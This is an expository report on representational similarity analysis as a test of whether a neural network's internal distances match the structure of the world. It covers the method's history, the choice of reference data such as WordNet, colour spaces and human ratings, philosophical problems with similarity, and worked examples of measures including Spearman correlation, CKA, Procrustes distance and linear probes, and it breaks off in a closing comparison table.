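# Representational similarity as a test of whether a model's internal structure matches the structure of the world

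## What is the test, and where does it come from?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems that have no parts in common, such as a brain and a computer program. It does this by checking whether both systems place the same items close together and the same items far apart. Neuroscientists named the method in 2008. Researchers now also apply it to artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, and some use it to compare a network with the world. For example, they might measure the distances between a network's internal states for thirty cities and check them against the distances on a map. This report calls this procedure a *correspondence test*. Agreement between the two sets of distances does not by itself show that the network contains a map of its own. That conclusion also depends on other things, starting with what the researcher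 measures.

### Layers, vectors and distances

A neural network is a chain of layers. The first layer turns the input into a list of numbers, each later layer turns the previous list into a new one, and the last layer produces the output. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, treats a network as a composition of functions, one per layer. Each number in a list is the activity of one unit in the layer, and the list a layer produces for one input is that input's *activation vector*. The input is a picture for an image network and text for a language model, so a language model gives the researcher a vector for the word "dog" in some sentence rather than for an actual dog.

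Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the usual way to picture this. Each unit supplies one axis of a space, a layer of *n* units has *n* axes, and an activation vector is a point in that space. With two units one could plot the points on graph paper. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, which nobody can draw, but the school formula for distance works in any number of dimensions:

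$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-y_k)^2}$$

Suppose a toy layer with two units produces (2, 1) for "dog", (3, 1) for "wolf" and (7, 5) for "trout". The distance between dog and wolf is then 1, between wolf and trout about 5.7, and between dog and trout about 6.4.

The result also depends on the distance measure, which the researcher chooses, since nothing in the network determines it. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. By this measure, the dog in the toy layer is almost as close to the trout (0.012) as to the wolf (0.010), although the three points have not moved. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a close relative, correlation distance, which ignores the overall level of activity, as a popular choice in brain research.

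Ten animals make forty-five pairs. We can record the distance between each pair in a table with the animals along both sides. We call this table the *model matrix*, and neuroscientists call it a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM.

### Why compare distances

A single activation vector can't be compared directly with the thing it represents. There is no rule for telling which numbers in a network's vector for "dog", if any, stand for the dog's fur, weight or ancestry. Retraining the same network from a different random start will also change these numbers, though the new network may perform just as well.

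A road map works the same way. The dot for Lyon looks no more like Lyon than like Lille, so we can't judge the map by studying one dot, but we can compare the distances between dots with the distances between cities. If Lille is closer to Paris than Marseille is, both on the map and on the ground, the map has that much right, and we can check every other pair of cities in the same way. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* introduces RSA with a similar example. Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo differ enormously in size, but that alone doesn't mean their layouts differ.

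The procedure is the same with animals. The researcher fixes a *stimulus set*, the items used in the test, and builds a second table with the same rows and columns, the *reference matrix*, from a source outside the model, such as a biological taxonomy. In this table, dog and wolf are close together, and the trout is equally far from both. Measured by ordinary distance, the toy layer also places dog and wolf close together and the trout far away, but its dog–trout and wolf–trout distances differ slightly. A *match score* summarizes the agreement over all pairs in one number, which in RSA is usually a correlation between the entries of the two tables.

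The correlation does not change if the map is turned upside down, printed at twice the size, or mirrored. A mirror-image map of France, with Brittany in the east, would therefore score as well as a correct one.

### From squares to brain scans

The idea is older than the neural networks people now apply it to. One account, going back to Aristotle, was that something in the head represents something outside it by resembling it. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed a resemblance between relations instead. They argued that what goes on in a person who thinks of a square need not itself be square, but should be closer to what goes on for a rectangle than for a flash of green light. An isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing that preserves relations. Shepard and Chipman called theirs a *second-order isomorphism* because it holds between the relations among objects and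 the relations among their representations, which leaves open what any single representation is like.

*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with vectors from one small language model, gemma-2-2b. The paper takes eighteen water words, from "ice" to "boiling water", and a scale of Celsius temperatures, and compares steps between the words with the corresponding steps between temperatures. For example, it compares the step from icy to boiling water with the step from 1 °C to 100 °C. Corresponding steps pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a mean cosine of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet the pattern of similarities among the water steps agreed with the pattern among the temperature steps at a rank correlation of 0.62, and looking only for a shared direction would have missed most of this agreement.

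The use of the test on artificial networks grew out of a dispute in philosophy. Paul Churchland had proposed that closeness between activation vectors captures closeness in meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this gives no way to compare two minds. They argued that your concept and mine can have similar positions in the same space only if we share the same dimensions, and that deciding when two dimensions are the same is the same problem as deciding when two meanings are. It is hard to see even how to start matching dimensions between two networks of different sizes.

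Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that two spaces can be compared without matching their dimensions, by checking whether the points stand at the same distances relative to one another in both. They measured this with the correlation between the two sets of distances. They tested the method on small networks that learned to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four codes, three of them versions of the measured light spectrum and one that numbered the samples in order. Networks that shared a code but started from different random weights had correlations above 0.87, and networks with different spectral codes had correlations above 0.8.

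The second figure is less striking than it looks, because the spectral codes already resembled one another before training, with correlations from about 0.6 to nearly 1. The numbering code had almost nothing in common with the others at the input, so it gives a harder test, and its agreement with them after training was somewhat lower. Even that code carried some colour information, because the samples came in order of colour. The experiment still gave the argument the support it needed, and Laakso and Cottrell published a fuller version in 2000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that their measure answers the objection about differently built networks, but is much less positive about whether it answers Fodor and Lepore's other complaint, that similarity, however well measured, cannot serve as a theory of meaning.

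The name came from neuroscience, where researchers faced the same difficulty. A brain scanner records activity in small blocks of tissue, or voxels, and a computational model has units, and no one knows which voxel goes with which unit. The same problem arises when comparing two people, two species, or two kinds of recording. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing the dissimilarity matrices instead of the activity patterns. They demonstrated this by comparing scans of early visual cortex and the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, with models of widely varying complexity. Their paper credits a long literature on similarity in psychology and mathematics, and Kriegeskorte (2015), in the workshop talk *Introduction to representational similarity analysis*, lists Laakso and Cottrell among the forerunners.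 But the 2008 paper made the procedure standard, and *The topology of representational geometry* puts its citations at over 3,300.

### Model, brain and world

Researchers now use RSA for three purposes that are easy to run together, since the arithmetic is nearly identical in all of them.

In a comparison of model against model, two networks process the same stimuli and the researcher correlates their matrices. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models, with whole sentences as the stimuli. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that networks with different random starts, sizes and designs tend to have similar internal representations, and that the similarity grows as models become larger and more capable. This agreement does not by itself show that the representations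 match the world, because the networks could share the same errors.

When a model is compared with a brain, one of the matrices comes from recordings of living tissue or from behaviour. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares image networks with human brain scans, electrode recordings from macaques and people's similarity judgments. It uses RSA because, as Kriegeskorte and his colleagues noted, the units on the two sides do not correspond. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* acknowledges that how closely networks and brains match is still in dispute. The brain is also just another system that represents the world, and its representation may be wrong.

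The correspondence test compares a model's internal structure with the structure of the world. Its reference matrix is meant to describe the items themselves, such as the distances in kilometres between cities or the degrees of kinship between species. RSA has long included comparisons of this sort, and Kriegeskorte and Kievit list among its uses testing whether a brain region reflects the properties of the stimuli. The comparison is stranger for language models, because a person in a scanner sees the picture of the dog, whereas a model trained only on text has processed only words about dogs. Williams describes a 2021 test in which Abdou and colleagues compared several language models' vectors for colour words with a standard coordinate system for colours and found a modest but statistically significant match. The open question is what such a match allows us to conclude.

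### From a score to a conclusion

Suppose a researcher runs the test on a language model, gets a high match score, and concludes that the model represents the layout of France or has the concept of a dog. That conclusion is justified only if four claims are true.

(a) *The reference matrix captures real structure.* A map of France rests on surveying, and few people would dispute it. A reference for animals is harder to choose. A taxonomy based on descent puts the dolphin nearer to the cow than to the shark, but someone sorting animals by appearance may do the opposite. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a similar divergence between people's judgments and activity in a high-level visual region. Both separated living things from lifeless ones, but only the judgments placed much weight on the distinction between natural and man-made objects. Matching a table of judgments therefore shows that a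 model agrees with the judges, but not necessarily that it matches the structure of the world.

(b) *The score exceeds what chance and measurement choices would give.* The *null baseline* is the score to expect when two matrices are unrelated, and it need not be zero. When Cowley and colleagues shuffled the labels on their water words, the correlation still averaged 0.31, because two steps that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever the pairing. The true pairing scored 0.62, higher than the shuffled ones (p ≤ 0.0002), so there is an effect, but the method alone accounts for half of that score. The choice of distance can also change a result, as in the dog and trout example.

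(c) *The match is with the world and not with something else that resembles it.* Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine an experimenter who looks for the brain's response to ripeness in apples, using a variety in which the ripe ones are red and the unripe ones green. A response to colour would then look like a response to ripeness. The experimenter can avoid this by using apples that can be ripe and green, so that colour and ripeness vary separately. The same problem arises for language models because of *co-occurrence statistics*, the record of how often pairs of words appear near each other in text. If writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together, a model could arrange city names by how often they co-occur and end up with something close to a map. In Williams's more general terms, a model's states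 may correspond to one structure only because that structure resembles another, and the other may explain the model's behaviour more directly.

(d) *The model uses the structure, and so represents it or has the concept.* A *structural correspondence* is a pairing of internal states with outside things under which relations among the first preserve relations among the second. Williams points out that with enough freedom in choosing the pairing, almost anything corresponds to almost anything. He therefore asks for *exploitation*, meaning that the system uses the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction. It notes that one can compare two tables of activity whether or not either system represents anything, and that representing something implies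 that the patterns serve some computation, or at the very least carry information about the thing represented. A match score cannot show that the model uses the structure, because researchers compute it from the vectors at one layer, and it would be the same if no later layer used their arrangement. To find out whether later layers use it, researchers have to disturb the arrangement and see whether the model's answers change.

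## What counts as the structure of the world?

Any conclusion from a correspondence test depends on the reference matrix, and researchers build these matrices from very different sources. Some use surveyors' measurements or calendars, others use dictionaries, and others ask people which things seem alike.

### Where the reference distances come from

Physical measurements, such as a surveyor's coordinates for Lyon, are the easiest reference to defend, but the researcher still has to choose how to turn them into distances. Oslo and Helsinki are about 14 degrees of longitude apart, which is roughly 790 kilometres that far north but about 1,560 at the equator. Applying the ordinary straight-line distance formula to raw latitudes and longitudes therefore overstates east-west distances at high latitudes relative to those near the equator. Dates are simpler, but a researcher may still want to space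 the 1990s more widely than the 990s, because writers have recorded much more about them.

When a program draws the stimuli, for example coloured shapes that differ only in size, hue and position, the researcher knows the settings behind every picture. Those settings completely describe the small world the researcher invented, and it is hard to find a more objective description. But they don't determine an overall distance between two shapes, because nothing in the program specifies how large a difference in size equals the difference between red and orange. The researcher has to choose how to weight the factors or make a separate dissimilarity matrix for each one.

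Class labels give the crudest table. Two items have distance 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. If the classes are species, a dog is as far from a wolf as from a mushroom. A score against such a table can show that the model groups items as the labelers did, but it can't show how the groups relate to each other. The labels may be based on anything from a DNA test to a quick look at a photograph.

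A taxonomy has more detail. The usual one in this field is WordNet, a database in which lexicographers have arranged the meanings of English words from general to specific. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, trace the chain for "golden retriever". It starts with "entity" at level 1 and passes through "animal" (7), "vertebrate" (9), "mammal" (10), "placental" (11), "carnivore" (12) and "dog" (14) before it reaches the breed at level 18. There are two common ways to get a similarity from such a tree. One takes the inverse of the shortest path:

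$$s_{\text{path}}(a,b)=\frac{1}{1+\ell(a,b)}$$

Here $\ell(a,b)$ is the number of links on the shortest route between the two entries, and the 1 prevents a division by zero when *a* and *b* are the same. The other uses the depth of the lowest shared ancestor, which is the most specific category that contains both items:

$$s_{\text{depth}}(a,b)=\text{depth}(\text{LCS}(a,b))$$

The least common subsumer (LCS) of two items in a taxonomy is their deepest shared ancestor. Wu and Palmer's similarity measure divides twice the depth of the LCS by the sum of the two items' depths. Subtracting the similarity from its maximum gives a distance.

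Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, preferred WordNet to human ratings because it gives "consistent, objective scores derived from a fixed taxonomy". The scores are consistent, since everyone who looks up the same two entries gets the same number, but they are less clearly objective. Filus and Żarski chose the path measure because earlier research had found that it agrees best with human judgment, and they treat WordNet as a stand-in for how people see similarity. The scores also depend on how finely the lexicographers divided each area, because the path formula counts every division as one step. "Golden retriever" is at level 18, for example, and "coral reef" is at level 8. Filus and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the depth measure stops tracking similarity when the shared ancestor lies above level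 5, near the top of the tree. They also had to correct some entries by hand, because WordNet's default sense of "plate" was the home plate in baseball and the pictures showed dishes.

Colour spaces have human vision built into them, although they look like physical measurements. The best known is CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976. It converts the measured spectrum of a light into a lightness value, a red–green value and a yellow–blue value. Its designers chose the formulas so that equal distances in the space would look like roughly equal differences in colour to a person with normal colour vision. Two lights with quite different spectra can have identical coordinates if the three types of cone in the human eye respond to them in the same way. A model that matches CIELAB therefore matches features of human vision as well as features of light.

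Human similarity ratings have no physical measurement behind them, and they behave in ways that distances do not. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% picked Hungary. When he replaced Poland with Norway, only 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary. He proposed that people sort the items they see into groups, then give more weight to the features that separate the groups. With Norway on the list, they group Sweden with Norway and Austria with Hungary. Adding an item to a rating study can therefore change the similarities among the other items, whereas adding a city to a map doesn't change the distances among the other cities. A matrix of ratings thus depends partly on the stimulus set.

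The wording of the question matters too. Pairs that people rate as more similar are usually rated as less different, and Tversky found a correlation of −0.98 between the two ratings for 21 pairs of countries. But 67% of one group judged West and East Germany to be more similar than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70% of another group judged the two Germanies to be more different than the other pair. People knew more about the Germanies, so they could think of more shared features and more differences.

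People also judged North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea. Ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so no arrangement of points can reproduce both judgments. Researchers can average the two directions, and Tversky accepted symmetry as a useful approximation in many settings, but averaging removes the asymmetry in people's judgments.

### A whale, a shark and a dog

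Comparing a whale, a dog and a shark shows how much depends on the choice of reference table. In WordNet, the chain of categories above "whale" runs through "cetacean" and "aquatic mammal" to "placental", where it meets the dog's chain. The shark's chain runs through the fishes and meets the other two only at "vertebrate". The last column below uses a cruder reference, which gives two animals a 1 if they share a habitat and a general body shape and a 0 if they do not. In every column, a higher number means more alike.

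| Pair | Level of lowest shared ancestor | Path similarity | Habitat and body shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale and dog | 11 (placental) | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 0 |
| Whale and shark | 9 (vertebrate) | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 | 1 |
| Dog and shark | 9 (vertebrate) | 1/10 = 0.10 | 0 |

Both WordNet measures put the whale nearest the dog, while habitat and shape put it nearest the shark. The ancestor and habitat columns have a correlation of −0.5, so a model that matches one perfectly must do badly on the other. The path column puts the dog slightly closer to the shark than the whale is, which I doubt any zoologist would defend. This happens because WordNet lists "dog" under "domestic animal" as well as "canine", and "domestic animal" sits directly below "animal", so the dog has a shorter path up the tree than the whale.

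The oddity is a flaw in one formula, but the disagreement over the whale comes from two facts about whales. They share a more recent ancestor with dogs than with sharks, and they have fins and live in the sea as sharks do. Filus and colleagues found a similar case when they compared the weights of an image network with WordNet. The network's weights for "coral reef" were close to those for "rock beauty", a fish that lives on reefs, although the lowest ancestor the two share in WordNet is "object", at level 3. The weights are probably close because photographs of one often include the other. This is a mistake when measured against the taxonomy, but it also reflects where the fish lives.

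### Similar in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1970) argued that any claim that two things are similar is incomplete until someone names the respect in which they are similar. It is incomplete in the same way as "it is to the left". His example was luggage at an airport. A spectator may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passenger about who owns them and where they are going. Which two bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why.

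Goodman argued that defining similarity over all respects at once does not avoid this. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything, and if they must share every property, nothing is similar to anything else. Measuring similarity by the number of shared properties also fails, he argued, because any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two.

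That sounds absurd, but it follows from a short calculation. Satosi Watanabe had published the result in 1969 as the "theorem of the ugly duckling", after the Andersen story, since it makes an ugly duckling and a swan as similar as two swans. Let a property be any class of objects whatever. To form a class from *n* objects, we decide for each object whether it is in or out, which gives $2^n$ possible classes. Now take two particular objects and count the classes that contain both. Those two are in, and each of the other $n-2$ may be in or out, so the number is

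$$2^{n-2},$$

whichever two objects we started with. With the whale, the shark and the dog there are eight classes: the empty one, three with a single animal, three with a pair, and one with all three. The whale and the shark share two of them, the class of just those two and the class of all three. The whale and the dog also share two, and so do the dog and the shark. (Goodman leaves out the empty class, so his total is seven.) Counting differences as well doesn't help, because the number of classes that contain one object and not the other is also the same for every pair.

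The theorem is sound, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of the two other assumptions that Blumson sets out in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* The first is that there is a property for every possible predicate, and the second is that resemblance depends only on how many properties things share and how many they don't. Many philosophers drop the first and hold that only some predicates pick out real properties, but Blumson argues that this helps less than it seems to. David Armstrong's well-known version, for instance, has no negative or "either-or" properties. Blumson, following John Bacon, argues that this version leaves each thing with at most one property, so all resemblances are equal again, this time at zero. Blumson therefore rejects the second assumption and weights properties by how natural or important they are. Goodman had considered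 weighting by importance and thought it hopeless, because importance shifts with every change of context and interest.

Biologists have tried something close to the unweighted approach. In the 1960s and 1970s, "numerical taxonomists" used computers to group organisms by overall similarity, hoping for a classification that didn't depend on theory. *Similarity* (2010), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, recounts that they got too many classifications, because different choices of components gave different groups. They also had to choose how similar two organisms must be to belong to the same group. Bacteriologists tended to use 70%, while other biologists used anything from 90% to 99%. Geneticists still use their methods to find clusters, but the methods never produced a theory-free tree of life.

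### Putting weights on features

Tversky had a way to write the weights down. In his *contrast model* each object is a set of features, *A* for object *a* and *B* for object *b*, and

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A).$$

The function *f* gives the total weight, or prominence, of a set of features. The three terms cover what the objects share, what only *a* has, and what only *b* has, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each term counts. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the less prominent object is more similar to the prominent one than the prominent one is to it. This is how Tversky explains the answers about North Korea and China.

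Suppose we list six features of the whale: it lives in the sea, has fins, is streamlined, breathes air, has warm blood and suckles its young. The shark has only the first three, the marine features, and the dog has only the last three. If every feature has weight 1, with $\theta=1$ and $\alpha=\beta=\tfrac{1}{2}$, the whale scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 with both the shark and the dog. If we double the weight of the marine features, the whale scores 4.5 with the shark and 0 with the dog. Doubling the other three instead reverses the result. Whether the whale is more similar to the shark or the dog therefore depends entirely on how we weight the features.

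Researchers can at least estimate the weights people give to features when judging similarity. Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of all 66 pairs among twelve vehicles, from bus to sled, and had another 40 people list each vehicle's features. Counting shared and unshared features predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.72. Weighting each feature by how many people had listed it raised the correlation to 0.87. So people asked the same question about the same set of things weigh features in a fairly regular way, and Goodman's description of importance as "volatile" is too strong for such cases.

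### Two replies

A researcher can answer Goodman's objection by specifying, before running the test, the respect in which the model and the world should be similar. For example, the test might be whether the model's distances between cities follow their distances in kilometres. Goodman also complained that naming the respect makes the word "similar" superfluous, since two things that are similar in being red are simply both red. This seems to me harmless for a correspondence test, and even useful. The researcher can then report only that the model's distances follow kilometres, which is about as much as the result supports.

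However, a researcher who looks at the model matrix first and then searches for a respect that fits it is likely to find one, because the ugly duckling calculation shows that any two items belong together in some class. Such a match is weak evidence until it holds for new items.

Goodman was milder about colours and tones, though he thought they had the same problem. Ordering pitches by frequency doesn't settle whether middle C is more like the C an octave above or the D next to it. He allowed that if many laboratory methods give closely agreeing maps of the hues, nearness on the map deserves to be the standard measure of their similarity, but he thought the experiments "create rather than reflect" that measure. By this standard, CIELAB is a respectable reference as long as it isn't treated as a discovery about light.

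The more ambitious reply appeals to natural kinds, which are groupings found in nature rather than invented by us. Such kinds are usually identified by how much you can predict about a thing from its membership. If you learn that an unfamiliar sea animal is a mammal, you can predict lungs, warm blood, milk and many details of its skeleton, because common descent has kept these traits together. You learn nothing further about one particular whale or one particular dog from the class that contains only those two animals. If natural properties carry more weight, as Blumson proposes, the tie in Watanabe's count disappears without depending on anyone's taste.

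I find the appeal to natural kinds convincing as a reason to exclude arbitrary classes, but much less convincing as a reason not to group whales with sharks. "Streamlined swimmer" also supports predictions about speed, drag and tail shape, and the physics of moving through water explains why whales and sharks ended up alike. Natural kinds therefore rule out most arbitrary similarity tables but still leave more than one sensible table for the same animals. A taxonomy may be the right reference for a question about ancestry, but that question already specifies the respect in which the animals are being compared.

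### One structure or many?

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) contrast two positions on the structure of the world. On the *realist* view, the world has a single structure that is independent of any observer and that a good enough observer can find. Their main example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which holds that capable models, given enough data and capacity, converge on the same representation because they are all approximating the same reality. On this view, an ideal reference matrix exists, even if we have only approximated it, and a model that departs from it still has more to learn.

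On the *pragmatist* view, a representation is good if it captures the differences that matter for what the system is trying to do. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is but doesn't need to simulate every particle in it. Bosch and colleagues side with the pragmatists. They borrow the term *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used it for the part of the world that a given organism can sense and act on. Bees see ultraviolet light but not red, so a colour space built for bees would be quite different from CIELAB and just as correct. The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis is that a system's constraints determine what it represents. An animal's constraints include its senses, body, goals and energy supply, and an artificial network's include its architecture, training data and objective. Systems should then have similar representations where their constraints overlap and different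 ones elsewhere. A network trained to tell dog breeds apart and one trained to find tumours will pick out different features, and neither has the better model of the world.

Bosch and colleagues' main evidence is that differences between systems follow a pattern. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor and humans have three. Migrating birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Many image networks rely on texture where people rely on overall shape. They argue that if all systems were heading for one best representation, their differences should look like scattered errors, but these differences look more like adaptations. They accept that some representations may be universal. For instance, echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers all reveal solid obstacles. Bosch and colleagues expect similar agreement wherever animals face the same problem.

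This is a good argument against the claim that every capable system will end up with the same representation, but a weaker one against realism about the world. Ultraviolet patterns on petals are there whether or not anything sees them, so a realist can hold that bees and humans each pick up part of one structure. Bosch and colleagues leave the philosophical dispute open and recommend pragmatism mainly because it suits what neuroscientists do. They also concede that a very large model might one day contain every Umwelt, though they predict it would still need a way to select the part relevant to a given creature.

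Realists and pragmatists differ mostly over how to interpret low scores in a correspondence test. If a language model places "whale" next to "shark" and scores poorly against WordNet, a realist who takes that taxonomy to be the true structure will conclude that the model represents whales incorrectly. A pragmatist will ask what the model needed to represent whales for. If most of its training text discussed whales as sea animals, a similarity table based on habitat may be a fairer reference, and the model may score well against it.

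Bosch and colleagues suggest that high similarity scores between networks and human brains are also partly due to the human Umwelt, the world as people experience it, in which nearly all the networks are built. People took the photographs, named the categories and designed the architectures. To find out how far the agreement extends, the researchers propose training networks under conditions much further from human life, for example on smells or echoes, and checking which ones still agree.

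## How is the match between model and world scored?

There are many ways to turn the two tables into a single number. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* gives formulas for more than thirty measures that work on activation vectors. Most were designed to compare one network with another, or with a brain, but they also work in a correspondence test if the reference takes the place of the second network. Different measures can give the same vectors very different scores because they differ in which changes to the vectors leave the score unchanged.

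### RSA from start to finish

The researcher first chooses the items and a layer. A language model requires a further choice, because it splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a separate vector for each token at every layer. For a sentence about Lyon, the researcher therefore has to pick one of these vectors or average several. *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), uses both the vector that feeds the model's final classifier and the average over all tokens. Comparing every layer gives the most detail, but when that takes too much computation, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* suggests the next-to-last layer as a compromise.

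Suppose four cities, A, B, C and D, lie along a straight railway at 0, 1, 3 and 7, in hundreds of kilometres. The chosen layer has two units and produces the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 2) for them. The model matrix holds the distances between these vectors, and the reference matrix holds the distances along the railway. Both matrices have zeros on the diagonal, and the half above it repeats the half below, so the researcher keeps only the entries below the diagonal. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 of these for *N* items, or six here.

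| Pair | Distance on the railway | Rank | Distance in the layer | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| B–C | 2 | 2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 3 | 1 |
| A–C | 3 | 3 | √8 ≈ 2.83 | 4 | 1 |
| C–D | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2 | 2 |
| B–D | 6 | 5 | √13 ≈ 3.61 | 5 | 0 |
| A–D | 7 | 6 | √20 ≈ 4.47 | 6 | 0 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns of distances. Spearman's correlation uses only their ranks. If *d* is the difference in rank for a pair and *n* is the number of pairs, then

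$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 6}{6\times 35}\approx 0.83.$$

The layer places C and D too close together. Their distance is the fourth smallest on the railway but the second smallest in the layer, which raises the ranks of B–C and A–C by one. The other three pairs keep their ranks.

Spearman's is one of several correlations in use. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, base the choice on what the reference predicts. Spearman's suits a reference that predicts only the order of the distances. If the reference predicts ties, as a table of class labels does, they recommend Kendall's τ-a, which compares every pair of distances and counts how often the two tables put them in the same order. Here 13 of the 15 comparisons agree and 2 disagree, so τ-a is (13 − 2)/15 ≈ 0.73.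 If the sizes of the gaps between distances are meaningful, as with kilometres, Pearson's correlation uses the distances themselves, and here it is 0.91.

The choice can make a larger difference than it does in these three numbers. If the second number in every vector is multiplied by ten, the cities form two tight clusters, A with B and C with D, about 20 units apart, which poorly matches a railway with stops at 0, 1, 3 and 7. But the six distances keep the same order, so Spearman's correlation stays at 0.83, while Pearson's drops to 0.47. Researchers often prefer Spearman's because they have no reason to expect a network to reproduce distances in proportion, but a network can score high on it even when the distances are quite severely distorted.

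When RSA uses Euclidean distance, shifting, rotating, mirroring or uniformly rescaling the whole arrangement of points doesn't change the score. With correlation distance, however, a rotation can change the score, because the average subtracted from each vector depends on the direction of the axes.

### Comparing arrangements in other ways

*Linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. Let *X* be a table with one row for each item and one column for each unit, after subtracting each column's average. Let *Y* be the same kind of table for the reference, which for the four cities is one column of positions. Multiplying each table by its own transpose gives two square tables, $K=XX^{\top}$ and $L=YY^{\top}$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is large and positive when items *i* and *j* lie in the same direction from the average item, and negative when they lie on opposite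 sides of it. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.96 for the four cities. It does not change under shifts, rotations, mirror images or uniform resizing, but it changes if we stretch one axis more than another.

CKA and RSA are closely related. The entries of a distance matrix are not independent, since moving city C alone changes three of the six distances. Diedrichsen and colleagues worked out how errors in the entries vary together and corrected for this. They showed that one corrected form of RSA is identical to linear CKA.

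*Procrustes distance* compares the points directly. It rotates or mirrors one arrangement until it lies as close as possible to the other, and then measures what is left over:

$$P(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F .$$

Here *Q* ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. If one table has fewer columns, we add columns of zeros. Researchers usually centre both tables first and often scale them to the same overall size, so that shifts and resizing don't affect the distance either. With that scaling, the distance runs from 0 for a perfect fit to about 1.41, and the four cities are at 0.32. The researcher can also see how much each item contributes to the mismatch, and so which city is out of place. But this measure requires coordinates in both tables. A table of similarity ratings has none, so the researcher would first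 have to find points whose distances approximate the ratings.

*Mutual k-nearest neighbours* drops nearly all of this information. For each item *i*, take the *k* items closest to it in the model, $S_k(i)$, and the *k* items closest to it in the reference, $T_k(i)$, and work out what share of them coincide:

$$m_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{|S_k(i)\cap T_k(i)|}{k}.$$

With *k* = 1 the four cities score 0.75, because three of them have the same nearest neighbour in both tables. A and B are each other's nearest neighbour, and D's is C. C's nearest neighbour is B on the railway but D in the layer. Huh and colleagues relied on this score when they argued for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A common variant, the Jaccard score, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined, instead of by *k*.

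Only near neighbours affect the score. If we cut a map of Europe along its borders and paste the countries back in random positions, most cities keep their nearest neighbours and the score stays high, although RSA and CKA would fall sharply. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of how further training alters language models, calculates CKA but counts only pairs that are near neighbours in both tables, so the size of the entries matters again within each neighbourhood.

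### What a probe measures instead

All of these measures compare one whole arrangement with another. A *linear probe* is a tool for a narrower question: whether someone could read a particular property off the vectors. The researcher takes a property with one value per item, such as the position of each city, and looks for weights *w* that turn the activation vectors into those values. The usual method is ridge regression, which minimises

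$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert z-Xw\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where *z* lists the values and λ sets the penalty on large weights. For the four cities without a penalty, the best readout is 1.8 times the first number minus 0.4. It predicts positions of −0.4, 1.4, 3.2 and 6.8, and accounts for about 99% of the variance. The second number gets a weight of zero.

That 99% is weak evidence by itself, since we fitted three adjustable numbers to four cities. A probe on a layer with thousands of units can fit any property of a hundred cities exactly, even one with randomly chosen values. Researchers therefore fit the probe on some items and score it on others.

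Even a probe that passes this check gives little information about distances between the vectors. Suppose C is the capital, and a third unit in the layer produces 10 for capitals and 0 for other cities. The vector for C becomes (2, 2, 10), and the other three vectors gain a zero. The old readout works exactly as before with a weight of zero on the new unit, but C's vector is now far from the other three.

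| Measure | Four cities | With the capital unit | What leaves the score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Spearman) | 0.83 | −0.03 | Shifting, rotating, mirroring or resizing; any distortion that keeps the distances in order |
| Linear CKA | 0.96 | 0.15 | Shifting, rotating, mirroring or resizing |
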